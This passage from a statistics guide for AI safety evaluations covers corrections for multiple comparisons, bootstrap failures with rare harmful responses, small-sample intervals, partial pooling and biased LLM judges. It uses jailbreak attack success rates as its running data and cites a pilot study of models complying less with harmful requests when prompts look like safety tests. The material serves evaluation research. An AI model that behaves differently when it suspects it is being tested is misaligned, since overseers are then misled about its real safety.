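The eight categories contain different prompts, so chance affects each one separately unless the prompts are related. But in comparisons between several models on one list, a model that does badly by chance looks worse than all the others at once. False positives then tend to occur together, which lowers the chance of having at least one.

Correlated comparisons need a smaller multiplier, but the reduction is modest unless the correlation is strong. Suppose an analyst compares model A with eight others, and all nine models have errors of the same size, with the same correlation between every pair. Any two of the eight differences then have a correlation of 0.5, and the multiplier falls only from 2.73 to 2.65. It would fall to about 2.35 at a correlation of 0.9, and to 1.96 if the comparisons were perfectly correlated.

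The Romano-Wolf procedure works in steps, as Holm's does, but also accounts for the correlation between models. The program redraws prompts, keeping all the models' labels on each prompt together to preserve that correlation, and finds the 95th percentile of the largest standardized deviation. Any comparison whose observed difference exceeds that number of standard errors is significant. The program then sets those comparisons aside, recalculates the percentile for the rest, and repeats until no further comparison passes.

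Arawjo compared eleven ways of handling p-values by how often they separated the best model from all the others. On simulated yes-or-no data, Bonferroni's correction did so in 21.0% of cases, Holm's in 21.9% and Romano-Wolf in 22.8%. Benjamini-Hochberg reached 26.0%, but it does not generally control the family-wise error rate. These gains are small, and adding prompts would help far more than switching corrections.

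Arawjo recommends Romano-Wolf for tests with 30 or more items, and Shaffer's procedure for smaller tests or when any model has fewer than five instances of the rarer outcome. Safety tests often meet that second condition, as the weapons category does with two harmful responses from A and none from B. Shaffer's procedure improves on Holm's by accounting for which null hypotheses can be true together. Among three models, if A and B differ, C cannot equal both, so at most one of the two remaining null hypotheses can be true. The procedure can therefore test the next p-value at 0.05, where Holm's would use 0.025. It has no such advantage when comparing one pair of models across eight categories, because a difference on fraud implies nothing about privacy.

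### Very many overlapping subgroups

Subgroups can also overlap. A Spanish-language fraud prompt belongs to the fraud group, the Spanish group and the Spanish fraud group. Dividing 5% by the number of groups would treat these groups as separate sources of error even though they share many prompts.

Cherian and Candès handle thousands of overlapping groups with a single bootstrap. Each time they redraw the whole data set, they compute how far every group's result moves from its observed value and keep the largest movement. However, the result for a group with three members varies so much that it would determine the width of every group's bounds. They therefore multiply each group's movement by measures of its share of the data, which reduces the influence of small groups but, on its own, makes their bounds too wide to be useful. A second adjustment makes the width shrink with the square root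 of the group's size, as an ordinary standard error does. Below a minimum share of the data, 1% in their examples, the bounds widen much faster as groups get smaller.

In one example, Cherian and Candès studied prediction ranges that should contain the right answer 90% of the time. From 4,000 simulated data points, they bounded this success rate in 1,275 overlapping stretches of the data at once. With 95% confidence, no stretch of length 1 had a rate below 80.2%, and none of length 2 had a rate below 83.0%. An auditor can examine any stretch, including the worst-looking one, without invalidating these bounds.

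The guarantee holds exactly only in large samples. In their simulations, bounds meant to hold for every group 90% of the time did so about 85% of the time with 400 data points, the size of the running example, and between 88% and 91% with 1,600.

One way to flag subgroups is to apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to bootstrap p-values. One audit used this method on COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, with data on 6,781 people. The audit looked for combinations of race, sex and age in which the share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated high-risk was at least 5 percentage points above average. With a false discovery rate of 10%, the procedure flagged nearly every group under 25, a pattern that an audit by race alone would have missed.

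Cherian and Candès's proof covers cases where the standard of comparison is known in advance and either the groups do not overlap or the outcomes are 0 or 1. It would therefore apply to a test of whether one model's ASR exceeds 10% in any of many overlapping groups. It does not cover paired differences between two models in overlapping groups, because those differences can be −1, 0 or 1, but Cherian and Candès expect the procedure to work more widely.

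### Why the largest difference is exaggerated

Corrections for multiple comparisons control how often an analyst declares a false difference, but they don't adjust the estimated size of the largest difference. The category with the largest observed gap usually has both a fairly large true gap and some chance error that widens it, so an analyst who singles out that category tends to overestimate its true gap.

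Suppose again that A's ASR is truly 6 points higher in all eight categories, with standard errors near 6. The largest of eight independent bell-shaped errors averages 1.42 standard errors, so the largest observed difference averages about 14.5 points, more than twice the true difference and close to the 16 points observed for cybercrime. The smallest observed difference averages −2.5 points. B would wrongly appear less safe in at least one category in about three tests out of four. But a reversal of 10 points, as for medical misinformation, would occur in only about 3% of tests.

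Dividing the same 400 prompts more finely makes the exaggeration worse, because there are more categories to choose from and each has a larger error:

| Categories | Prompts in each | Standard error (points) | Average largest difference | Average smallest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 100 | 4.2 | 10.3 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 50 | 5.9 | 14.5 | −2.5 |
| 16 | 25 | 8.4 | 20.8 | −8.8 |

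The true difference is 6 points in every row. *Mind the Gap* (Gui, 2026) reports a similar widening in a test of whether models notice everything that must change when someone edits the text in an image. The models' success rate varied by a factor of 2.7 across five broad categories and by a factor of 6.3 across finer subtypes. Some of the extra variation may be real, but a finer breakdown of the same data can never show a smaller spread, because the pooled rate for a category lies between its subtypes' rates. Gui labels the subtype result exploratory, which is appropriate for 776 items divided among 19 subtypes.

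An ordinary bootstrap does not remove this bias. If the analyst selects cybercrime and then redraws its 50 prompts, the difference varies around 16 points across redraws, and the interval is the same as if the analyst had chosen the category in advance. The redraws come from the original labels, so they carry over the chance variation that made cybercrime stand out.

Selecting the worst category afresh in each redraw doesn't help directly either. The largest redrawn difference averages about 19 points, because each redraw adds new luck to the old. Subtracting the extra 3 points as an estimate of the bias leaves about 13, which would still be about double the true value if all the true differences were 6. The observed differences are more spread out than the true ones, so cybercrime has the largest difference in more redraws than it would if the categories were really equal, and the bootstrap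 underestimates how much luck was involved. The simultaneous interval of −2 to 34 points allows for the selection but is still centred on the exaggerated 16. Partial pooling corrects the estimate itself by moving each category's estimate towards the average.

### Testing the largest difference on fresh prompts

Fresh prompts remove the bias because chance variation in their results played no part in choosing the category. The testers pick cybercrime from the first test, write new cybercrime prompts, and estimate the difference from the new prompts alone. If the true difference is 6 points, the new estimate will average 6, however large the first one was. The testers also make only one comparison, chosen beforehand, so the test needs no correction for multiple comparisons. Combining the old prompts with the new ones would bring back part of the bias.

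The new prompts must contain different requests from the original 50, because rewordings or reruns would keep whatever made the originals unusually hard for A.

Testers should base the size of the second test on the smallest difference that would change a decision, not on the first estimate. With the share of discordant pairs seen in cybercrime, 66 new prompts would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 16 points. If the true difference is 6 points, the same test has only a 17% chance of detecting it, and the testers would need about 515 prompts for an 80% chance. A retest with 66 prompts could therefore miss a real weakness and lead them to dismiss it.

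When new data are unavailable, Cherian and Candès suggest splitting the existing data. An analyst uses one part to discover subgroups, for example with a program that searches for groupings with high error rates, and the other part to test them. The test is valid however many groupings the analyst searches, because the second part plays no role in choosing them. But splitting a small test makes its estimates less precise. Halving the running example would leave 25 prompts per category for the search and 25 for the test, with a standard error of about 8 points in each half. An auditor of past court decisions cannot create more defendants, but red-teamers can usually write more prompts, so a second round of prompts is normally the better choice for them.

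## Small subgroups and rare harms

The best remedy for a small subgroup is to add prompts, but testers often have to report on the prompts they already have. In the running example, model A gave two harmful responses to the 50 weapons prompts and model B gave none. A single harmful response about weapons could do great damage, so readers will want to know how far they can trust B's perfect score, but the bootstrap is misleading on this question.

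### Zero harmful responses in 50

All 50 of B's responses to the weapons prompts are labeled 0, so every bootstrap redraw has an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Taken literally, this interval would mean B never gives a harmful response about weapons.

If B's true rate of harmful responses is p and the prompts are independent, the probability that B gives no harmful responses to 50 prompts is (1 − p)⁵⁰. That probability is 36% for a true rate of 2% and falls to 5% for a true rate of 5.8%, so any rate up to about 5.8% is reasonably compatible with B's result. The rule of three approximates this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of prompts, which gives 6% here.

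The interval for the difference between the models has a similar fault. The list contains two prompts on which only A failed and none on which only B failed, so A can't fail less often than B in any redraw. The exact McNemar p-value for a split of 2 to 0 is 0.5, so there is little evidence that the models differ. But the percentile interval runs from 0 to 10 points, which looks like good evidence that B is at least as safe as A.

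The bootstrap works when the list contains plenty of both outcomes. But if model B fails on 1% of weapons requests, a list of 50 will contain no failures 61% of the time. Resampling from such a list can't produce a failure.

### How often the intervals miss

To check an interval procedure, researchers can simulate tests with a known true rate and count how often the interval contains that rate. This share is the procedure's coverage, which should be 95% for a 95% interval. With 50 prompts and a true rate of 2%, the bootstrap's coverage cannot exceed 64%, because 36% of tests have no harmful responses and give an interval of 0% to 0%.

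Bowyer and colleagues ran such a check on 100 true success rates drawn at random between 0% and 100%. They simulated 200 tests for each rate at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, 95% intervals from the usual formula contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, with 10,000 redraws each, also fell clearly short of their stated coverage in small tests. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval came close to their stated coverage at every size.

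Most of the simulated models had rates far from 0%, so this check favors the bootstrap more than a typical safety test would. It also favors the Bayesian interval, which starts from the assumption that all rates from 0% to 100% are equally likely. The simulated rates were drawn that way, which guarantees that a Bayesian interval has the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the simulations with rates clustered around particular values. The Bayesian intervals were then often too wide in small tests, but their coverage was generally at least as good as the usual formula's.

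Arawjo tested intervals for paired comparisons as well as for single rates. One set of simulations used artificial data, with true rates from 2% to 98% for the single-rate intervals. The other drew small samples from the results of large public benchmarks and treated the full benchmark's result as the true value. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for yes-or-no results.

| Interval | Artificial data, 50 prompts | Artificial data, 100 prompts | Benchmark data, 50 prompts | Benchmark data, 100 prompts |
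|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model's rate, percentile bootstrap | 87.8% | 91.4% | 93.6% | 95.3% |
| One model's rate, Wilson | 95.2% | 94.6% | 95.8% | 96.2% |
| Paired difference, percentile bootstrap | 82.8% | 88.6% | 93.5% | 95.5% |
| Paired difference, Bonett-Price | 97.5% | 96.7% | 96.9% | 96.8% |

Arawjo warns against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items, partly because none reached its nominal coverage on paired yes-or-no data even with 100. That finding holds only for the artificial data. On the benchmark data, the percentile bootstrap's coverage was slightly below 95% with 50 items and had reached 95% by 100.

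The artificial data include deliberately lopsided cases, such as one in which the first model alone fails on 8% of items, both fail on 2%, and the second model never fails alone. The benchmarks are mostly tests of knowledge and reasoning, where both successes and failures are common. A category such as weapons looks much more like the lopsided case, so the artificial results are more relevant to safety work. The BCa refinement had lower coverage than the plain percentile interval on the artificial paired data, at 77.9% with 50 items and 85.6% with 100.

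The number of discordant pairs therefore matters more than the number of prompts. The bootstrap and the formula agree on the full comparison of A and B, which has 72 discordant pairs, but the weapons category has only two.

### Should safety studies give up the bootstrap?

Several safety studies from 2026 use the bootstrap with far fewer than 100 resampling units, which goes against a literal reading of Arawjo's advice. *PRISM* resampled 19 families of scenarios, *Beyond Detection* resampled 20, and Kaplan resampled sets of 30 questions.

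Each family or question in these studies has many responses, so its result is an average instead of a single 0 or 1. On artificial data with continuous scores, the percentile bootstrap's coverage for a paired difference was 91.7% with 15 items and 93.5% with 30. If averages over families behave similarly, a published 95% interval has about 92% or 93% coverage, which is acceptable. This reasoning fails when nearly all the harmful responses come from one or two families.

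The standard alternatives to the bootstrap also assume that prompts are independent. In the running example, five rewordings of a request had a correlation of 0.4, and ignoring it made the interval about 40% too narrow. An interval that narrow contains the true difference only about 78% of the time, and adding more requests of the same kind does not improve its coverage. A bootstrap that resamples whole requests gives intervals that are slightly too narrow, but it is much better than a small-sample formula that treats rewordings as separate evidence.

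The advice therefore suits a harm category with 50 separate prompts and few harmful responses. It is not a reason to use formulas for independent data on clustered data. Bowyer and colleagues offer a third option for clusters, a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate. It was the only method with the right coverage at every size in their clustered simulations, although they generated the data from a model of the same form.

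### Better intervals for the weapons category

The usual formula computes the standard error at the observed rate, which is why its interval vanishes at 0%. The Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927, computes it at each possible true rate instead. It keeps every true rate p that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed rate. With r for the observed rate, n for the number of prompts and z = 1.96, the ends of the interval are

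[ r + z²/2n ± z × √( r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For B, r is zero and the formula reduces to an interval from 0 to z²/(n + z²) = 3.84/53.84, or 7.1%. This upper limit exceeds the 5.8% found earlier because a two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% for error at each end, while the 5.8% limit allows the full 5% at one end. For A's two harmful responses, the interval runs from 1.1% to 13.5%.

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a statement of how likely each true rate was before the test, and updates it with the data. If the prior treats all rates as equally likely, then after h harmful responses to n prompts the updated distribution is a standard curve called a beta distribution:

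Beta(1 + h, 1 + n − h)

For B this is Beta(1, 51), and the middle 95% of it runs from 0.05% to 7.0%, almost the same as the Wilson interval. Unlike a confidence interval, it supports a direct statement of probability. Given this prior, B's true rate has a 95% probability of lying in that range. Comparing the two models' curves gives a probability of 88% that A's true rate on weapons is higher than B's. That is some evidence in B's favour, well short of proof. (This calculation treats the models' results as independent. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a paired version but consider the simpler one reasonable.)

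The interval depends on the prior. A uniform prior assumes that failure rates of 2% and 90% on weapons requests are equally likely, which few people believe of a released model. A Beta(1, 19) prior, which expects a rate of about 5%, lowers the upper end of the interval from 7.0% to 5.2%. This has the same effect as adding 18 harmless responses to the data, so an analyst who uses such a prior needs to justify it.

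For the difference between two models on the same prompts, the Bonett-Price interval makes a small change to the ordinary paired formula. It adds one prompt on which only A failed and one on which only B failed, and then proceeds as usual. The counts for weapons become 3 and 1 out of 52:

difference = (3 − 1)/52 = 3.8 points

standard error = √( 4 − 2²/52 ) / 52 = 3.8 points

95% interval = −3.6 to 11.3 points

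| Weapons category | Ordinary formula | Percentile bootstrap | Small-sample interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's ASR (2 of 50) | −1.4% to 9.4% | 0% to 10% | 1.1% to 13.5% (Wilson) |
| B's ASR (0 of 50) | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% (Wilson) |
| Difference, A − B | −1.4 to 9.4 points | 0 to 10 points | −3.6 to 11.3 points (Bonett-Price) |

The added prompts matter most when there is least data. If the models had behaved alike on all 50 prompts, the ordinary formula and the bootstrap would both give a difference of zero with no uncertainty, while the Bonett-Price interval would be −5.3 to 5.3 points. The correction is modest in a category with more discordant pairs. For cybercrime, it changes the interval from 3–29 points to 2–29 points.

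Arawjo chose Bonett-Price as the default for paired yes-or-no data because its coverage stayed high in the worst scenarios as well as on average. Its lowest coverage in any artificial scenario was 92%, against 89% for the paired Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues and 1% for the percentile bootstrap. However, its intervals were wider, averaging 26 points on the artificial data against 19 for the bootstrap. An analyst who reports all eight harm categories still has to adjust for the number of comparisons, and with the multiplier of 2.73 the weapons interval widens to between −6.6 and 14.2 points.

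### A pilot study with 20 requests

Small samples can also make two reasonable analyses of the same data disagree. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) reports a pilot study of whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like a safety test. The study worded each of 20 requests in two ways and presented each wording as part of an internal safety evaluation, as a message from a live user, and as a standalone request. Each model answered every version seven times, producing 42 responses per request and 840 in total.

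Burnat and Davidson tested whether further training had changed the effect of the evaluation label on harmful compliance, meaning that the model helped with a harmful request. They compared the base version of OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with the version that the institute had trained to follow instructions. The planned test, a logistic regression with standard errors clustered by request, gave a p-value of 0.025 for the interaction between training and label. A studentized bootstrap that resampled the 20 requests 1,000 times gave a p-value of 0.18.

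Burnat and Davidson attribute the gap to a known problem with standard errors for rare events. The counts show how this could happen. The instruction-trained model gave 48 harmful responses: 10 with the evaluation label, 20 with the live-user label and 18 with neither. Only 8 of the 20 requests produced any, and a single request produced 29 of the 48. When the program redraws 20 requests, it leaves that request out 36% of the time and includes it more than once 26% of the time.

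The studentized bootstrap divides the shift in each redraw by that redraw's own standard error. The standard error becomes erratic if a redraw contains very few harmful responses, or if nearly all of them come from copies of one request. When it is far too small, the ratio is enormous. A modest number of such ratios is enough to make the observed result, 2.25 standard errors from zero, look unremarkable.

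Neither 0.18 nor 0.025 is clearly the right p-value. The bootstrap's value is affected by its unstable standard errors, and the regression's value depends on a clustered standard error designed for many clusters, when 20 is close to the minimum. Burnat and Davidson point out that 99.5% of the redraws kept the same sign. Doubling the remaining 0.5% gives a third figure, 0.01, but this kind of bootstrap tail probability is not a test of the null hypothesis. Since the p-value can be 0.01, 0.025 or 0.18 depending on the method, the data are too thin for any of these figures to settle the question.

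A simpler comparison in the same study shows how little data supports such results. The instruction-trained model gave fewer harmful responses with the evaluation label than with the live-user label, a difference of 3.6 points with a reported p-value of 0.024. The labels made no difference on 14 of the 20 requests, and the other six all went the same way. Chance alone would produce that agreement among six requests once in 32 times, which gives an exact p-value of 0.031. This is the lowest value an exact two-sided test on six requests can produce, so the reported 0.024 presumably comes from a bell-curve approximation.

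Burnat and Davidson call the study a pilot and plan a version with 480 requests. They estimate from the pilot that this last comparison needs 439 requests for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### What a clean result says about rare harm

B's clean result on weapons rules out high failure rates. A model that failed on 10% of weapons requests would get through 50 of them without a failure only about once in 190 tests. But for the most serious harms, failure rates far below 1% may matter, and an unsafe model with such a low rate would probably pass all 50 requests, as a safe model would.

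Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, which divides the probability of the result at a higher, worrying rate by its probability at a lower, acceptable one. A ratio near 1 means that the result fits both rates about equally well. For a test of n independent prompts without a harmful response,

likelihood ratio = [ (1 − higher rate) / (1 − lower rate) ]ⁿ

Kaur uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, and takes the lower rate to be half the higher one because safety reports often claim a reduction of 50%. A model that fails on 0.1% of such prompts passes the whole test 59% of the time, and one that fails on 0.05% passes 77% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 0.59/0.77, or 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should still give the higher rate a probability of 44% after a perfect score.

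| Rates compared | Chance of a clean result at the higher rate | Chance at the lower rate | Likelihood ratio | Clean prompts needed for a ratio of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% v 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 | 458 |
| 0.1% v 0.05% | 59% | 77% | 0.77 | about 4,600 |
| 0.01% v 0.005% | 95% | 97% | 0.97 | about 46,000 |

If the rates being compared are ten times lower, the test must be ten times as large to tell them apart equally well. B's 50 weapons prompts therefore separate a rate of 1% from one of 0.5% about as poorly as 520 prompts separate 0.1% from 0.05%. The likelihood ratio for the 50 prompts is 0.78.

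The first row shows that clean results can be informative under Kaur's argument. At a rate of 1%, a perfect score on 520 prompts is strong evidence. It is stronger evidence than one harmful response, which would also favour the lower rate, since the testers should expect about five at 1% and between two and three at 0.5%. At a rate of 0.1%, a single harmful response counts against the model, with a likelihood ratio of 1.54, and carries more weight than a perfect score. The two results carry equal weight at a rate of about 0.13%.

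When a harm is rare enough, using a larger list of prompts is no longer practical. If testers can run at most 100,000 prompts, a perfect score reduces the odds of the higher rate by less than half once that rate is below about 0.0014%, or one response in 72,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm is this rare, because nobody has good measurements, but developers would need other kinds of evidence for harms that might be.

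A better attack can provide such evidence. Suppose that a team of red-teamers would break 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones. If the team fails once, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, which would take roughly 4,400 clean prompts to match at a rate of 0.1%. An attack that breaks 90% of both kinds of model gives no information when it fails. These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, and real ones are hard to measure because testers rarely have models that they already know to be safe or unsafe. The formula also assumes independent prompts, so a perfect score on rewordings of the same requests is weaker evidence than the table suggests.

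Comparisons between models have the same problem. If one model fails on 1% of weapons requests and another on 0.1%, the first fails ten times as often. But a test with 50 prompts will record no failures for either model more than half the time. A table that reports 0% for both should include the number of prompts each model was tested on, or readers will take the tie as evidence that the models are equally safe.

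### Partial pooling

The methods so far treat each category alone. But the other seven categories also contain information about how A and B compare on medical misinformation, since they come from the same two models and the same judge. An analyst can ignore this information and report −10 points for medical misinformation. At the other extreme, the analyst can ignore the categories and report 6 points for everything. Partial pooling is a compromise between the two:

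pooled estimate = w × category's own difference + (1 − w) × average difference

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the category's own difference, and τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the true differences between categories. If a category has little data, s is large, w is small and the estimate moves most of the way to the average. If the categories truly differ a lot, τ is large and each estimate stays closer to the category's own result.

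The analyst has to estimate τ from the data. A common method uses the excess of Cochran's Q, which was 11.6, over the 7 that chance alone would give on average. With v for 1/s² in each category,

τ² = (Q − 7) / ( sum of v − sum of v² / sum of v ) = 4.65 / 0.25 = 18.6

so τ is 4.3 points. The average, in which each category has a weight of 1/(s² + τ²), is 5.4 points. For medical misinformation, s is 5.8 points:

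w = 18.6 / (18.6 + 34.0) = 0.35

pooled estimate = 0.35 × (−10) + 0.65 × 5.4 = 0.0 points

| Category | Own difference (points) | Standard error (points) | Weight on own difference | Pooled estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 16 | 6.5 | 30% | 8.6 |
| Fraud | 12 | 6.7 | 29% | 7.3 |
| Harassment | 10 | 5.8 | 35% | 7.0 |
| Privacy | 8 | 6.8 | 28% | 6.1 |
| Self-harm | 4 | 5.6 | 37% | 4.9 |
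| Hate speech | 4 | 5.6 | 37% | 4.9 |
| Weapons | 4 | 2.8 | 71% | 4.4 |
| Medical misinformation | −10 | 5.8 | 35% | 0.0 |

The range of estimates shrinks from 26 points to less than 9. Cybercrime falls from 16 points to 8.6, an appropriate correction for the most extreme category. The weapons category's own result gets a weight of 71%, which is too high because its standard error of 2.8 points is based on only two discordant pairs and is too small. Using the Bonett-Price standard error of 3.8 points would lower the weight to 56%.

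The pooled estimate for medical misinformation is zero, but its 95% interval runs from about −7.5 to 7.5 points, so A and B may still differ in safety there. The interval is also too narrow because it treats τ as known. Eight categories are too few to estimate τ precisely, and the pooled estimates depend heavily on it. If τ were zero, every category would get the same estimate of 5.0 points. If it were 10 points, the estimate would be −6.0 for medical misinformation and 12.9 for cybercrime.

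A hierarchical Bayesian model handles this by giving τ its own prior and averaging over its plausible values. It can also model the counts of harmful responses directly, which avoids the faulty standard error for weapons. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute released HiBayES, a framework for fitting such models to AI evaluations. One of its aims is to support evaluations with very few results, sometimes fewer than 20.

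### Can pooling hide a real exception?

The formula treats the eight true differences as draws from a single bell curve, which is a reasonable starting point when nobody knows in advance which category will differ. But suppose B's developer trained it on unreliable medical texts, and its true failure rate on medical misinformation is 10 points higher as a result. The pooled estimate would then hide an important weakness because B is safer on fraud and cybercrime, even though those categories have nothing to do with the medical texts. The company with the health app would be worse off using the pooled figure than the raw one.

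The danger is clearer when an analyst pools the models' rates instead of the differences between them. A similar calculation on B's eight ASRs raises its rate on weapons from 0% to about 7%, which is at the top of the Wilson interval. B's failures on fraud and privacy raise the estimate, even though A also did far better on weapons than on anything else, which suggests that models in general have stronger safeguards in this category. An analyst who pools should therefore choose a quantity that could plausibly be similar across categories, and the difference between two models usually meets that condition better than either model's own rate.

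The main reply to the objection is that pooling changes a category's estimate less as the evidence for a difference grows. With 500 medical prompts and the same 10-point gap, the standard error for that category would fall from 5.8 to 1.8 points. The estimate of τ would rise from 4.3 to 9.6 because the categories would clearly differ, and the pooled estimate for medical misinformation would be −9.5. Pooling hides an exception only while the evidence for it is weak, as it is with nine discordant pairs. The raw estimate is also unreliable then, because medical misinformation was singled out for having the most extreme result of the eight categories.

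That reply is right about estimates but incomplete about decisions, because pooling keeps the average error low across all eight categories and the health company cares about only one. If the company had reason to suspect B's medical answers before the test, the analyst should build that into the model, for example by leaving medical misinformation out of the common average. If the suspicion came from the results, the company should look at both figures, −10 and 0. The larger the gap between them, the more it needs additional medical prompts, and a report that gives only the pooled figure would hide that gap.

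## Errors of measurement that differ between models and subgroups

Adding prompts narrows a confidence interval, but the interval can still be centered on the wrong value. Suppose a model never gives a harmful response, but the judge labels 10% of its responses as harmful. On 10,000 prompts, the model's measured attack success rate (ASR) will be close to 10%, with a 95% interval of about 9.4% to 10.6%, although the true rate is zero. The calculations for models A and B have so far assumed that the judge is always right. If it isn't, some of the differences between models and between subgroups may come from measurement errors.

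### What an attack success rate estimates

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, the probability that an ASR estimates depends on three choices: the population of prompts, the criterion for a harmful response, and the rule for turning one or more responses into a result for each prompt. Two ASRs are comparable only if the probabilities they estimate are worth comparing and each ASR measures its probability accurately. A medical trial that compared three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another would fail the first condition, however many patients it had.

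The choice of prompts can make the results for a whole harm category misleading. In a large comparison of attacks, Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for prompts about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts in that category against OpenAI's usage policy and found that one clearly violated it, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. The models may look weak in this category mainly because answering most of its prompts would not clearly break the policy.

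### One response or the best of 392

The counting rule can matter even more. Huang and colleagues reported ASRs of 31% and 89% for two methods of attacking Llama 2 13B Chat. They judged a single response to each prompt for the first method, but for the second they generated 392 responses to each prompt and judged the one that a scoring model picked. The second rule comes close to counting an attack as successful if any of the 392 responses was harmful.

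If each response has a probability p of being harmful, and the responses are independent, the probability that at least one of K responses is harmful is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p at 1% and K at 392, this is 1 − 0.99³⁹² = 98%.

| Chance of harm in one response | Best of 10 | Best of 50 | Best of 392 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 32% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39% | 98% |
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

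Readers therefore cannot tell from the two published figures which method is more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues also repeated the baseline test from Chu and colleagues' study, sending each of 160 unaltered prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a setting that makes its responses vary widely. For 83% of the prompts, at least one of the 50 responses was judged harmful. The best attack in the original study had reached 88%, though with a different judge.

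Two models can also have the same ASR with one response per prompt and very different ASRs with many. Suppose one model always fails on 10% of prompts and never on the rest, while another has a 10% chance of failing each time it responds to any prompt. Both have an ASR of 10% with one response per prompt, but with 50 the first stays at 10% and the second reaches 99.5%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this in real models. Making the answers more random left the single-response ASR near 20% over most of the range, but raised the best-of-49 ASR because more prompts had a small chance of succeeding.

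Scoring a single response suits a claim about ordinary use, and scoring the best of many suits a claim about an attacker who can keep trying. But Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that the judge's mistakes accumulate when the best of many responses is scored. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, a completely safe model will have a best-of-392 ASR of 98%. Real errors probably repeat on similar responses, which would lower that figure. Beyer and colleagues recommend keeping the two kinds of ASR separate and checking many-trial successes by hand.

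### How the judge's errors enter the rate

Two numbers describe a judge that gives yes-or-no labels. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it labels harmful, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it labels harmful. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 responses are harmful, the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 2%. The judge flags 45 of the 50 harmful responses and 19 of the 950 harmless ones. That makes 64 in all, an ASR of 6.4% where the true rate is 5%. In general,

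expected ASR = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. If the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, false alarms and misses cancel at a true rate of about 17%. Below that, false alarms outnumber misses, so fairly safe models will usually look worse than they are.

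If the judge has the same TPR and FPR on two models, subtracting one expected ASR from the other gives

expected difference = (TPR − FPR) × true difference

Equal errors therefore shrink the gap between the models without reversing it. Ratios are distorted more when harm is rare. For true rates of 1% and 0.1%, the same judge would give ASRs of about 2.9% and 2.1%, so one model would appear to fail 1.4 times as often as the other instead of ten times.

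Real judges can be much worse than this one. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automatic judges with the majority vote of human raters on 596 responses. A classifier built for the task found 97.4% of the harmful responses, and 83.5% of the responses it flagged were harmful. Three general-purpose language models found 6% to 65% of the harmful responses, and 81% to 94% of the responses they flagged were harmful. For every 100 responses that the raters called harmful, the classifier would flag about 117 responses in total, and the weakest language model would flag 6 or 7.

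### When the judge errs more on one model

Testers often rely on having used the same judge for every model. That protects a comparison only if the judge makes the same errors on each one. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both have a true rate of 50%, with a judge that is right about 80% of each model's responses:

| | TPR | FPR | Share judged correctly | Expected ASR |
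|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 76% | 16% | 80% | 46% |
| Second model | 90% | 30% | 80% | 60% |

The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge, and a check of its overall accuracy on each model would not reveal the problem. (The error rates follow from the ASRs and accuracies in the example.)

A difference in the judge's FPR could also explain the difference between A and B. Suppose that both models gave harmful responses to 40 of the 400 prompts, and that the judge caught 36 of the 40 for each model. If it also flagged 42 of A's harmless responses and 18 of B's, the totals would be the observed 78 and 54. The FPR would be 11.7% on A and 5.0% on B, and the whole 6.0-point difference would be due to judge error.

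Published results show that judges treat models differently. In results cited by Chouldechova and colleagues, a rule-based judge gave an attack an ASR of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge reversed the order, with 64% and 36%. Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on about 5.27 million responses and found discrepancies of up to 24% between models and 25% for specific attacks, with clear differences even among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B model. At least one of the judges must be favouring some models, though the disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong. The two judges in Afrasyab's clinical study also disagreed far more about some models than about others.

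Response style is one likely cause of these differences. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) cites earlier work in which response style changed a judge's miss rate on harmful responses by up to 24 percentage points. Models from different developers usually differ in style, so a judge may also misclassify their responses at different rates.

### When the judge errs more in one subgroup

The formula also applies to subgroups. Suppose a model has a true rate of 5% in each of two harm categories, and the judge has a TPR of 90% in both. The judge's FPR is 2% in the first category and 10% in the second, perhaps because harmless answers in the second look more like harmful ones.

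first category: 0.9 × 5% + 0.02 × 95% = 6.4%

second category: 0.9 × 5% + 0.10 × 95% = 14.0%

The model appears to fail more than twice as often in the second category. With 1,000 prompts in each, the 95% interval for the difference is about 5.0 to 10.2 points. The difference is 5.7 standard errors from zero, so it would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for a million comparisons. With only 50 prompts in each category it would usually not be significant, so in this case a larger test is more likely to mislead.

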